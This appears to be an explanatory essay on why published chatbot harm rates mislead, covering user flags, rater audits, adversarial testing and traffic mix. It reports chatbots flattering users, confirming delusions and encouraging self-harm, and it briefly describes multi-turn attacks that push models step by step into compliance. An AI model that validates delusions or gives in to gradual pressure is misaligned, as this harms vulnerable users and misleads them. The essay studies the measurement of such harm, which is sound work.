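# Why headline harm rates from public chatbot deployments can mislead

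## What does a published harm rate claim?

A harm rate is the number of events counted as harmful divided by the number of things examined, over a stated period. Companies publish such rates for their own chatbots, and outside testers publish them too. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), posted in the first days of the chatbot's public demo, reported that users flagged 0.11 percent of the chatbot's responses as inappropriate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.15 percent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) ran 420 automated attacks on chatbots from four companies, and 145 of the attacks, or 35 percent, obtained the harmful content in full.

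These figures measure different things, so they can't show that chatbots became about three hundred times worse between 2022 and 2026, as a side-by-side comparison might suggest. Meta AI's figure measures how often people chatting with a bot objected to what it wrote. OpenAI's measures how many ChatGPT users are in distress, regardless of how ChatGPT replies. The audit's measures how often someone who is determined to get forbidden material, and knows a few tricks, succeeds.

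### The parts of a rate

Any such figure has an event that somebody counted, a way of finding it, a denominator (what the count is divided by), a population and a period. For the three above they are:

| | Meta AI | OpenAI | Steel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A reply that a user marked as inappropriate | A user whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | An attack that extracted the harmful content in full |
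| How found | Users clicking thumbs-down and giving a reason | A detection system run over real traffic | A second AI model judging each reply |
| Denominator | The bot's replies | Users active in the week | Attacks run |
| Population | US adults trying a research demo | ChatGPT's users | An attacker model pursuing ten harmful aims, in English and French |
| Period | The first days after launch, August 2022 | One week | One round of tests, published June 2026 |

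A test result is tied to the version of the product tested, which the company may since have replaced. The test has no period in the ordinary sense, because results don't accumulate from one week to the next.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) adapted a template from evidence-based medicine to make these choices explicit in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Before counting events, the analyst specifies the subjects at risk, the opportunity that exposes them, the risk event to count and the timeframe. For self-harm, they took conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked in how many per calendar year the chatbot encourages the idea or fails to discourage it. Choosing teenagers instead of conversations as the subjects would be just as legitimate but would give a different answer.

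Their template has no field for how the event was detected, because they grade the evidence in a separate step. A template for chatbot harm rates needs one. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real conversations that people had shared publicly, the proportion containing toxic chatbot replies ranged from 3.0 to 5.8 percent, depending on the detection method.

### People in distress, unsafe answers and injuries

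OpenAI's weekly figure is a rate of user states, so it would be the same even if ChatGPT answered every one of those people perfectly. The audit counted unsafe outputs, which are chatbot answers that break a stated rule about harmful content or conduct. An injury is something that happens to somebody in the world, such as a suicide or a fraud. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) covers part of this distinction, using "AI incidents" for actual harms and "AI hazards" for potential dangers. Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025) adds that an injury counts as AI harm only if a direct link runs from the system's behaviour to the damage, a sequence Hoffmann calls the "chain of harm".

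Converting a rate for one of these events into a rate for another requires numbers that the published rate does not contain. Mengesha and colleagues tried this for self-harm, adding an assumption at each step. They applied OpenAI's 0.15 percent to every major chatbot. They estimated that those chatbots had about 243 million weekly users in the United States in December 2025, which gives about 365,000 people in distress a week. How many of them got a bad answer depends on the model. With one conversation per person, the 8 percent failure rate that they assigned to ChatGPT for the last three months of 2025 gives about 29,000 bad conversations a week. With the same share of users in distress, the 60 percent that they assigned to the period up to July would give about 219,000.

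Those failure shares are also unreliable. For real users, OpenAI had published only an estimated 65 percent fall in replies that missed its standard, without the starting rate. Mengesha and colleagues therefore based their shares on OpenAI's results from "challenging" test conversations. OpenAI selects these conversations because models are likely to fail on them, and it warns on the same page that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The resulting total for 2025 was about 4 million US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. That total is probably too high for this reason alone, and the published figures are not enough to work out by how much.

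Recorded injuries are far fewer. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's incident monitor, which gathers news reports, and removed duplicates and stories that merged many cases into one. That left three US cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm in 2025, with a harm count of four. That count is a minimum, because incident databases depend on journalists, as Hoffmann points out about a similar collection, and so over-represent whatever attracts attention. But the 4 million figure is not an estimate of injuries. Some bad answers go to people who come to no harm, and some go to testers. A person may also be hurt after a conversation in which every reply followed the rules.

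Incident databases can mix up distress among users with harm caused by AI. When Mengesha and colleagues had a language model tally the matching harms in the nonprofit AI Incident Database, the count rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries. One of them relied on OpenAI's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking, so the tally counted people in distress as people harmed by AI.

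### Generated or shown

An unsafe output can also mean either what the model generated or what the user saw. These can differ because a chatbot product may include filters, which can refuse a request before it reaches the model. Filters may also check the model's answer and block it, stop it midway or add a crisis line, as Steel and colleagues describe. When an answer is blocked or stopped, the model has generated text that the user never saw or saw only in part.

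OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a safety report issued with the image generator, describes a test in which the company generated 3,112 images from prompts it had written to elicit forbidden pictures. Its grading model classified 685 of them, or 22.0 percent, as breaking policy. The filters caught 658 of those, and the other 27, or 0.9 percent of all the images, would have reached a user.

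Whether two products appear to differ in safety can depend on which of the two rates is reported. In the same generator's "thinking" mode, which reasons before it draws, 6.7 percent of images broke policy, less than a third of the standard mode's rate. The rates at which unsafe images got past the filters were nearly equal for the two modes, at 0.8 and 0.9 percent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* also separates blocked images from missed ones for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of two successor models. The filters blocked an unsafe image on 21.9 percent of adversarial prompts and missed one on 1.09 percent. All of these figures come from adversarial prompts, and OpenAI says that they do not represent ordinary use.

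For text, readers often get only one of the two rates. The main content-safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) ran "on the model without system-level safeguards", so their scores measure what the model generates. On its alignment blog, OpenAI has reported rates measured with the full set of safeguards on, which it describes as "deployed-system behavior rather than the model in isolation". User reports can cover only what people saw. Meta AI's demo marked where BlenderBot 3 had detected and avoided an inappropriate response, but users could not flag the response it had avoided.

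The relevant harm rate depends on the reader. A parent needs the rate for what the app displays. The rate for what the model generates matters more to a firm that builds its own product on the same model, because the firm uses the API (the interface for developers), where the vendor may apply few filters.

### Three ways of getting a rate

The simplest way to measure harm is to let users report bad answers. In the BlenderBot 3 demo, people could click thumbs-down on any message and say whether it was off-topic, nonsensical, rude, spam-like or bad in some other way. These reports, called user flags, cost the company very little, but they exist only when someone bothers to click.

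A company can also draw a random sample of real conversations from its own traffic, called a live-traffic sample, and pass it to a detector, which decides whether an answer counts as harmful. The detector can be a classifier, a grading model or a human reviewer. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's process in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their main analysis covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from employees, Enterprise accounts and the API. Grading models then labelled the chatbot's last reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues define their rates as outputs of this procedure, which they have validated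 but say "may be imperfect".

Researchers outside the companies have no such access, so they recruit volunteers or collect conversations that people have made public. For *Safety Nudges* (2026), 45 participants let a browser extension read their chats for two weeks, and an auditing model flagged 2,908 of 6,674 replies, or 44 percent. That is many times the share of conversations with toxic replies in *ShareChat*, which also applied detectors to real conversations. The two rates measure different things, since a reply can trigger a risk warning without being toxic.

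In the remaining method, the tester chooses the prompts. An adversarial test uses prompts that are likely to produce failures; red-teaming, in which people or models play the attacker, is one form of it. In the audit by Steel and colleagues, the attacking model opened each conversation harmlessly and pushed step by step towards its aim, while a judge model scored the replies. They say this simulates a determined user with some knowledge of how to gradually get a model to comply, not someone naively asking for information. Adversarial testing is useful because some failures are too rare to find by sampling. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a sample of 1 million would probably miss. The drawback is that the tester, rather than the public, determines which conversations are counted in the denominator.

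### Who publishes these figures, and why

Meta AI published its flag figures while defending its decision to release BlenderBot 3 to the public, after some of the chatbot's offensive replies had surfaced. OpenAI uses its hard-prompt tests mainly to compare each model with the one before, which requires tests that models still fail. So it built the benchmark in the GPT-6 Astra card around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well.

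Developers also want to forecast harm rates. Williams and colleagues took real past conversations, had a new model write the next reply and counted the failures, a method they call deployment simulation. The estimate can help a company decide whether to release the model, and the company can check it against live traffic afterwards.

Auditors tend to write for a regulator or a legislature. Steel and colleagues at McGill University published fifteen days after the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would place safety duties on consumer chatbots, and they offer their results as evidence for minimum standards. They measured harmful compliance but not excessive refusal, arguing that a chatbot that refuses too much loses customers and so gets fixed, whereas users harmed by a chatbot rarely stop using it. Campaign groups also run tests. The Center for Countering Digital Hate posed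 as 13-year-olds on ten AI platforms and asked for help with planning violence. The McGill brief cites its result, a 76 percent rate of harmful help, as evidence that the danger is real.

Academics sometimes choose not to calculate a harm rate. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) reports on 150 conversations about suicidal thoughts with each chatbot. The researchers wrote five opening messages at each of three levels of severity and used each message ten times. They did not mark replies right or wrong, because there is no single correct reply to a person who turns down help. Instead, they reported how often each behaviour occurred, including some they thought might be harmful, such as dropping the referral to outside help after the user refused it.

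## Who flags bad answers, and what do flags miss?

Meta AI's 0.11 percent counts only the replies that someone flagged. BlenderBot 3 is an unusually well-documented example of what such a count misses, because Meta AI later paid people to rate the same chatbot's messages and published the results. The chatbot is now obsolete, and its error rates don't tell us how often 2026 systems fail. But users still leave most replies unrated, and later studies help explain which ones.

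### The 0.11 percent

Meta AI announced the demo on August 5, 2022. A few days later it added a note by Joelle Pineau, who ran its fundamental research group. She wrote that the figure came "from feedback provided by 25 percent of participants on 260K bot messages", which implies about 286 flags.

Three quarters of the participants gave no feedback. If the 260,000 messages went to all participants, and those who gave feedback received a quarter of them, or 65,000, their flag rate was 286 divided by 65,000, or 0.44 percent, four times the headline figure. They probably chatted longer than the silent participants and so received more than a quarter of the messages, which would lower the rate somewhat.

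The sentence can also mean that the 260,000 messages went only to people who gave feedback. In that case, 0.11 percent is already their rate, and the rate over all messages is lower. The note mentions 70,000 conversations, so if the 260,000 messages covered everyone, there would be fewer than four bot messages per conversation. Conversations in a later, larger dataset from the demo averaged about twelve. But the flag rate in that dataset, calculated over all the bot's messages, was almost the same, at 0.10 percent. It is unclear from the note which reading is right.

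An earlier figure, 0.16 percent, came from a small trial before the launch, with users Meta AI had attracted through a few advertisements. They flagged about 15 of the 9,197 messages the full-size model sent them. People testing a smaller version flagged about six of 15,088 messages, or 0.04 percent. Meta's researchers later recalled that the trial users were much less hostile than the crowd that arrived after the press coverage. So the flag rate was, if anything, higher among the less hostile users, although with about 15 flags the difference could be chance.

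### What paid raters found

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations between the launch and mid-November 2022, with about 2.76 million bot messages. About 31 percent of users gave feedback, and 19 percent of conversations contained at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users flagged 0.10 percent of the bot's messages as inappropriate, 0.85 percent as off-topic and 1.04 percent as nonsensical.

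Xu and colleagues then paid online crowdworkers to judge about 13,000 messages from both sides of the conversations. Three crowdworkers saw each message, and the majority decided whether it was good or bad and, if bad, why. They found 1.1 percent of the bot's messages inappropriate, eleven times the share that users had flagged. (The rate for the humans' messages was 10.3 percent.) Roughly half of the sample came from the bot, so its 1.1 percent represents about 70 messages. Sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.4 percent, which is still at least eight times the flag rate.

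Crowdworkers judged all 2,272 messages that users had flagged as inappropriate and called 45.8 percent of them good, so one in eleven overstates the share of inappropriate messages that users caught.

### Working out how much users caught

Let p be the true share of messages that are harmful, s the chance that a harmful message draws a flag, and e the chance that a harmless one does. The flag rate f is then

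f = p·s + (1 − p)·e

The first term represents deserved flags and the second represents mistaken ones. If a company publishes only f, readers have one equation with three unknowns and can't solve for any of them.

For BlenderBot 3, the ratings let us calculate s and e. Out of every 100,000 bot messages, about 1,100 were inappropriate and users flagged about 100. Raters judged 46 of the flagged messages to be good, which leaves 54 correct flags. Users therefore flagged 54 of the 1,100 inappropriate messages, so s is about 5 percent. They also flagged 46 of the 98,900 harmless messages, so e is about one in 2,000. Mistaken flags still make up nearly half of all flags because there were about 90 harmless messages for every inappropriate one.

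The 5 percent is approximate. "Bad" is a wider category than "inappropriate", so the 54 hits may include messages that raters found merely nonsensical, which would make the true catch rate lower. Users may also have flagged some inappropriate messages for a different thumbs-down reason, which would make it higher. As a check, we can count the flags given for any reason on messages that raters also judged bad. These come to about 1.1 percent of the bot's messages. Raters judged 16.9 percent bad, so users caught about 7 percent of all bad messages.

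The paper reports that 0.10 percent of messages were flagged as inappropriate, but its own counts, 2,272 out of 2.76 million, give 0.08 percent, which lowers s to about 4 percent. As Xu and colleagues explain, the data also come only from adults who chose to share their conversations. Participants could withhold any conversation, and the withheld ones may have been better or worse than the rest.

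Some of the "mistaken" flags may be differences of opinion, and the user is not always the one who is wrong. In its first trial, Meta AI counted a message as bad if any one of three raters disliked it, and by that rule raters agreed with 79 percent of users' dislikes. The later study required a majority. None of these corrections is likely to raise the catch rate from a few percent to a high level.

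The catch rate also differed between groups of users. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the demo's safety classifier, a program that screens for offensive content, had marked more than 5 percent of its messages unsafe, and standard otherwise. The last row below gives the result of the flagging equation for each group.

| | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
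| Bot messages that users flagged as inappropriate | 0.099% | 0.104% |
| Bot messages that raters found inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% |
| Share of the users' flags on messages that raters judged good | 44% | 50% |
| Estimated share of inappropriate messages that users caught (s) | 9% | 2% |

Someone with only the flags would conclude that the bot behaved equally well in both groups, when raters found four times as much inappropriate content in one as in the other. Xu and colleagues call their 5 percent cut-off "relatively arbitrary", but a cut-off of 2 percent makes the contrast sharper. Users then flagged 0.097 and 0.103 percent of messages, while raters found 0.3 and 1.9 percent inappropriate. (The overall 1.1 percent is an average of the two groups, so it depends on how much of each the demo attracted.)

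People in adversarial conversations gave less feedback of nearly every kind, which explains part of the gap. They flagged about 4 percent of all bad messages, compared with 8 percent in standard conversations. A general reluctance to give feedback would therefore explain a drop of about half. But the flagging rate for inappropriate messages fell by about three quarters, which suggests that many of these users did not mind receiving them.

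### Why people stay silent

Whether people flag an answer depends on who they are and what the answer did for them. A company therefore can't fairly estimate its harm rate by removing the mistaken flags and multiplying the rest by twenty, as it could if users flagged a random one in twenty harmful answers.

The most ordinary reason people don't flag bad answers is that they are busy talking. Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023), in *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, had 40 Americans chat with BlenderBot 3 for ten to twenty minutes and then interviewed them. Participants said they were willing to give feedback to help research, scoring about 4 out of 5 on average. But rating a message meant interrupting the conversation. "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it," said one, who would leave any evaluation until afterwards. Behrooz and colleagues infer that the more absorbing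 a chatbot is, the less feedback it will get. Their evidence for that is thin. Giving the bot a face made it more engaging, but participants who saw the face said they were slightly more willing to give feedback, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Feedback can be even scarcer in a working tool. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports on a coding assistant, Cider Chat, in which developers rated about 0.6 percent of replies, in 2 percent of conversations. The researchers instead looked for satisfaction or annoyance in what the developer typed next, and could do this in about 67 percent of conversations. This method covers far more conversations, but it can only detect harm that the user is unhappy about.

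Some users want the harmful answer. Meta AI required participants to agree not to deliberately provoke offensive statements, yet more than a quarter of the conversations in the later data were adversarial. A person who has spent ten messages coaxing a slur out of a chatbot has little reason to flag it, and doing so would draw attention to the broken agreement. Someone who asks for help with a fraud and gets it has even less reason to flag the answer.

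Hostile users can also give false feedback. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) simulated "trolls" who deliberately label safe messages unsafe and unsafe ones safe. When half the labelers were trolls, the error rate of a safety classifier trained on the labels rose from 4 to 31 percent. In the real demo, raters disagreed with flags from adversarial conversations only slightly more often than with other flags, so Xu and colleagues think much of that feedback was sincere.

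Other victims can't flag a bad answer because they aren't the ones using the chatbot. They include a person deceived by a message that a chatbot drafted for a swindler, and a husband whom a chatbot diagnoses as a narcissist based on his wife's account of an argument. Some users are also harmed without knowing it.

### Answers that harm people and please them

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this last kind of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript seldom shows what a person's values are, so they mostly measure "disempowerment potential", which means that a conversation is of a kind that could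 disempower someone.

One Claude model first removed conversations where the question hardly arises, such as purely technical ones. It also removed those in which the user had malicious aims, because the researchers did not think that a chatbot should empower such a user. A more capable Claude model then graded the rest. For beliefs, "mild" covers flattery or letting a small factual error pass, "moderate" covers endorsing a questionable belief, and "severe" covers confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information. Anthropic summarises the results in approximately these rates, as shares of all conversations:

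| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In severe cases of distorted belief, users told stories of surveillance or a divine mission, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". Users then built more elaborate stories on each confirmation. In cases involving value judgments, users asked whether they or somebody else was in the wrong, and Claude called partners and relatives "toxic" or "abusive". In the most common form of distorted action, Claude wrote a complete script for a personal message, and the user seemed to send it as written.

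Some conversations contained evidence that the potential harm had occurred. For example, the user had acted on a false belief or returned to say they regretted sending a message. Sharma and colleagues found such signs for beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, for actions in 0.018 percent, and for value judgments in none. They think these figures are probably lower bounds. Users who regret taking Claude's advice may never return to say so, and those who still believe something false have no reason to express regret.

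The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whether they concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions. The share fell well below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values or adopted a judgment that was not their own, but it stayed above average when there were signs that they had adopted a false belief.

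This evidence is limited because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Anthropic also points out that people who give ratings may not be typical and probably over-report both very good and very bad experiences. Still, if users had noticed and disliked these distortions, approval should have been lower.

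For a flag count the implication is worse than under-reporting. Suppose that people rate distorting conversations as often as any others. Since a larger share of those ratings are thumbs-up, a distorting conversation is less likely than an ordinary one to get a thumbs-down, which means that s is smaller than e. The flagging equation can be rearranged as

f = e + p·(s − e)

When s is smaller than e, the bracket is negative, so more harm produces fewer flags. The supposition may be wrong, since people attached to a chatbot may rate it more often than others do. But a low rate of thumbs-down would be no evidence that this sort of harm is rare.

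The effect of user ratings also depends on how a company uses them. Developers commonly train chatbots with a preference model, a program that predicts which answer people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, choosing the answer it scored highest from up to 32 candidates. Choosing from more candidates did not much change the share of disempowering answers. This preference model therefore did not favor such answers, as users seemed to, but using it did not do much to screen them out either.

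### The same problem in drug safety

Medicine has relied on voluntary reports for decades. Doctors, pharmacists and, in many countries, patients can report suspected side effects to a regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared these reports with side effects found by intensive monitoring. In the median study, 94 percent of the side effects had gone unreported.

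That is close to the 95 percent of inappropriate messages that BlenderBot's users did not flag, but the match is a coincidence. A doctor who reports a side effect has medical training and is describing a patient, whereas a chatbot user is judging a message they just received and can flag it with a button next to it.

Even serious drug reactions often go unreported. In five studies of general practice, a median of 80 percent of serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95 percent of all reactions. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95 percent. Reporting rates vary widely even among dangerous skin reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review, cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition, and the national programme had received reports of only 4 percent of them. In a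 group of 81 Australian patients with severe skin reactions, 71.6 percent of cases had been reported. A single multiplier to correct for underreporting would therefore be badly wrong for at least one of these groups.

A 2009 review found that under-reporting of adverse drug reactions was strongly related to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) updated that review in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*.

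### What flags are good for

Flags are a poor measure of harm rates, but they help reviewers find bad messages. Of the 2,272 BlenderBot messages flagged as inappropriate, raters judged about 1,230 to be bad. At a rate of 1.1 inappropriate messages per hundred, raters would have had to read more than 110,000 randomly chosen messages to find that many inappropriate ones. This comparison overstates the saving, because "bad" is a broader category than "inappropriate", but the saving is still large.

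Flags also come from situations that the developer did not think to test. The demo already had a safety classifier that replaced offensive replies with a stock phrase, so any offensive reply that reached a user was one the classifier had missed. The older public tests did not reflect what people would type into the demo. Xu and colleagues retrained the classifier on the crowdworkers' judgments of messages from the demo, including every message that users had flagged as inappropriate. Its score at recognising unsafe demo messages, which penalises both misses and false alarms, rose from 51 to 98 out of 100. Its scores hardly changed on three of the older tests and fell from 86 to 79 on a fourth, made of deliberately tricky messages.

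When a developer uses flags to find kinds of failure, it does not matter much that users miss 19 cases in 20, as long as they report some of each kind. But flags will not reveal kinds of failure that users enjoy or never notice. Sharma and colleagues found such failures by running a classifier over conversations, whether or not anyone had complained.

### Can the trend be trusted if the level can't?

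A company might accept all this and still defend using its flag count to track progress. If users flag one in twenty harmful answers every month, a falling flag rate should mean the chatbot is getting safer.

Even if s and e stay constant, flags fall by a smaller proportion than harm does. If BlenderBot's inappropriate messages fell by half, from 1,100 to 550 per 100,000, deserved flags would drop from 54 to 27, but the 46 mistaken flags would remain. The total would fall from 100 to 73, or by about a quarter. If users also became twice as likely to flag the remaining inappropriate messages, perhaps because the company had made the button bigger, the total would return to 100 even though harm had halved.

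Xu and colleagues' data allow a small test with real users. They trained an improved model, BlenderBot 3x, and collected crowdworkers' ratings and users' flags for the old and new versions.

| | Raters, old model | Raters, new model | Users, old model | Users, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad for any reason | 14.7% | 5.6% | 1.63% | 1.40% |
| Inappropriate | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.15% | 0.07% |
| Off-topic | 3.2% | 1.0% | 0.67% | 0.30% |
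| Nonsensical | 4.6% | 2.5% | 0.38% | 0.52% |
| Repetitive | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.15% | 0.26% |

Raters found 62 percent fewer bad messages in the new model, but users flagged only 14 percent fewer. Flags fell for inappropriate and off-topic messages, but rose for nonsensical and repetitive ones even though raters found fewer of those errors.

The test is weak because the raters judged replies only in conversations that had been safe up to that point, whereas users talked about whatever they liked. The flags also came from only 957 conversations. If these were of the usual length and divided evenly between the models, the apparent halving of inappropriate messages is a change from about nine flags to about four. Because harmful answers are rare and flags on them are rarer, a small service may need months of data to tell an improvement from chance.

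Over months, though, the users also change. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential rose over a year of rated conversations, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The timing roughly fits the release of two new Claude models, but the rise was spread over several months, and Sharma and colleagues say they cannot attribute it to any one cause. Users may have become readier to confide in Claude, or different people may have started giving ratings. Better models could also raise the rate by reducing other complaints. Suppose that of 1,000 rated conversations, 50 are distorting and 500 are complaints about simple mistakes. If better models halve the mistakes and those complaints disappear, 750 rated conversations remain. The same 50 distorting conversations then make up 6.7 percent of the total instead of 5 percent.

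Drug regulators have the same difficulty, though they have been keeping records for much longer. According to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, the growth in reports to the European database seems to come mainly from patients and other non-professionals reporting non-serious reactions, after legal changes that took effect from 2012. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, a study of German reports about young patients, lists media attention and the newness of a drug among the other influences on reporting, and says it is impossible to work out how much each contributes. Similar influences affect chatbot flags, such as a news story about a scandalous reply or the release of a new model that many people want to test.

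Comparing flags is most informative when two versions of a chatbot run at the same time for a short period, with the same buttons and users assigned at random. The two groups of users are then alike, so a sudden jump in complaints about one version is a good reason to investigate it. But the new version can still change which failures people notice. For example, flags will fall if it stops insulting users but starts agreeing with their delusions, because users are less likely to notice the second failure.

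## How does the mix of users and requests change the rate?

A chatbot's harm rate depends on its traffic mix, meaning the shares of different kinds of users and requests. A chatbot that often fails with hostile users and seldom with anyone else will have a high rate in a week when many hostile users turn up. This would be true even if experts reviewed every answer and the rate didn't rely on users' flags.

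### The overall rate as a weighted average

Suppose a chatbot sends N messages to several groups of users. Group g receives n_g of them, and h_g of those are harmful. The overall rate R is the total of the h_g divided by N, which we can rewrite as

R = Σ (n_g / N) × (h_g / n_g) = Σ w·p

Here w is a group's share of the traffic and p is the harm rate within that group, so the overall rate is an average of the group rates, weighted by traffic.

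Paid crowdworkers rated BlenderBot 3's messages in standard and adversarial conversations. Standard conversations contained 71 percent of the bot's messages, and 0.59 percent of those were rated inappropriate. Adversarial conversations contained the other 29 percent, of which 2.4 percent were rated inappropriate.

R = 0.71 × 0.59 + 0.29 × 2.4 = 0.42 + 0.70 = 1.1 percent

Over 60 percent of the inappropriate messages came from the adversarial conversations. With 5 percent adversarial traffic, the same model would have scored about 0.68 percent, and with 60 percent about 1.7 percent. Two companies running identical copies of BlenderBot 3 could thus publish rates that differ by a factor of two and a half. (These figures are rough, since each group's rate is based on only a few dozen inappropriate messages.)

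Publicity and design can both change the mix of users and requests. After the press covered the launch of BlenderBot 3, many people wanted to talk to it about divisive politics, Facebook, Meta and its chief executive. Xu and colleagues had seen much less of this in their small trial before the launch. They also note that most players behaved well in LIGHT, an earlier game that scored people on how well they played a character.

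The reweighted figures also depend on how the analyst defines the groups. If the cut-off for an adversarial conversation is 2 percent unsafe messages instead of 5, the adversarial group contains 53 percent of the bot's messages, and the group rates are 0.3 and 1.9 percent. The weighted average is still 1.1 percent. But a service with "5 percent adversarial traffic" would have a rate of 0.38 percent instead of 0.68, because the lower cut-off leaves the standard group with a lower rate.

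### One model at four levels of hostility

Xu and colleagues also tested a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3 on excerpts from the demo's conversations. The model wrote the next reply, and an updated safety classifier judged it. The researchers sorted the excerpts into four levels, using the original classifier's count of safety violations in the conversation and an automatic judgment of the bot's original reply.

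| Level | Safety violations in the conversation | Verdict on the original reply | Unsafe replies, original small model | Unsafe replies, retrained small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Good | 1.8% | 0% |
| 1 | At least 1% | Good | 10.0% | 0% |
| 2 | At least 1% | Bad | 20.4% | 0.2% |
| 3 | At least 5% | Bad | 35.8% | 0.2% |

The original small model's replies were unsafe 1.8, 10.0, 20.4 and 35.8 percent of the time at the four levels, a twentyfold rise from the lowest to the highest. Hostility doesn't account for all of this rise, because levels 2 and 3 contain only situations in which a version of the bot had already answered badly. Levels 1 and 2 have the same threshold for violations and differ in whether the original reply was good. The test also ran without the filter that the public demo used. For both reasons, the 35.8 percent is not comparable with the 2.4 percent that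 crowdworkers found in adversarial conversations.

The last column is for a model that Xu and colleagues retrained to change the subject when a conversation became unsafe. Its rate is almost the same at every level. Moving a share of traffic from one group to another changes R by that share multiplied by the difference between the two groups' rates, so the traffic mix would hardly affect this model's overall rate. Its rates are probably too low, though, because the classifier that scored the replies had also picked out unsafe examples for training.

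### A safer model with a higher rate

A change in the mix can hide an improvement. Suppose a company replaces its chatbot's model and, in the same month, adds a voice mode that attracts people who want to talk about their problems. The company reviews 100,000 conversations with each model and classifies each conversation as routine or sensitive.

| | Old model: conversations | Old model: harmful | New model: conversations | New model: harmful |
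|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90,000 | 450 (0.5%) | 70,000 | 280 (0.4%) |
| Sensitive | 10,000 | 400 (4%) | 30,000 | 900 (3%) |
| All | 100,000 | 850 (0.85%) | 100,000 | 1,180 (1.18%) |

The new model has a lower harm rate in both groups, yet its overall rate is 39 percent higher. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happens because sensitive conversations, which have a higher harm rate with either model, grew from 10 to 30 percent of traffic.

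Standardisation corrects for this by weighting both models' harm rates by the same mix. Demographers do this when they compare death rates in a country with many old people and a country with few. On the old mix, the new model's rate is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.66 percent, against 0.85 for the old one. On the new mix, the old model's rate would have been 1.55 percent, against 1.18 for the new one. The change of mix added 0.70 percentage points and the better model subtracted 0.37, giving the observed rise of 0.33.

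If the new model is better in one group and worse in another, the choice of weights can determine which model has the lower overall rate. Suppose the new model's rate in sensitive conversations were 4.5 percent instead of 3. Its overall rate would then be lower than the old model's on the old mix (0.81 percent against 0.85) but higher on the new mix (1.63 percent against 1.55). A single standardised rate would hide the most important fact, that the new model is worse for people in distress.

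Standardisation is the right way to judge whether the model improved. But the unadjusted rate is the relevant one for measuring how much harm is happening, since 1,180 conversations went wrong instead of 850. The company also can't blame the rise on its users alone, because it chose to add the voice mode. A model's behaviour can affect the mix too. Sharma and colleagues point out that models with different personalities attract different people.

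Standardisation only corrects for groups that somebody has measured. Sharma and colleagues examined whether a change of topics explained the year-long rise in disempowerment potential among rated conversations with Claude. The six riskiest topics had become more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the shift towards them can't explain the whole increase. The rise within topics doesn't necessarily mean that Claude got worse. Signs of vulnerability among users also rose substantially over the same period, and weighting by topic doesn't correct for a change in who is asking about a given topic.

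The groups should also not depend on how the model behaves. If BlenderBot 3 provoked a user into abuse, the conversation could move from the standard group to the adversarial one, and some of the bot's effect on the harm rate would then look like a change in the mix.

### How the mix changes over time

Risk in current chatbots varies widely by topic. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8 percent of Claude conversations on relationships and lifestyle. The figure was roughly 5 percent for health and wellness and for society and culture. It was below 1 percent for software development, which accounted for about 40 percent of all conversations.

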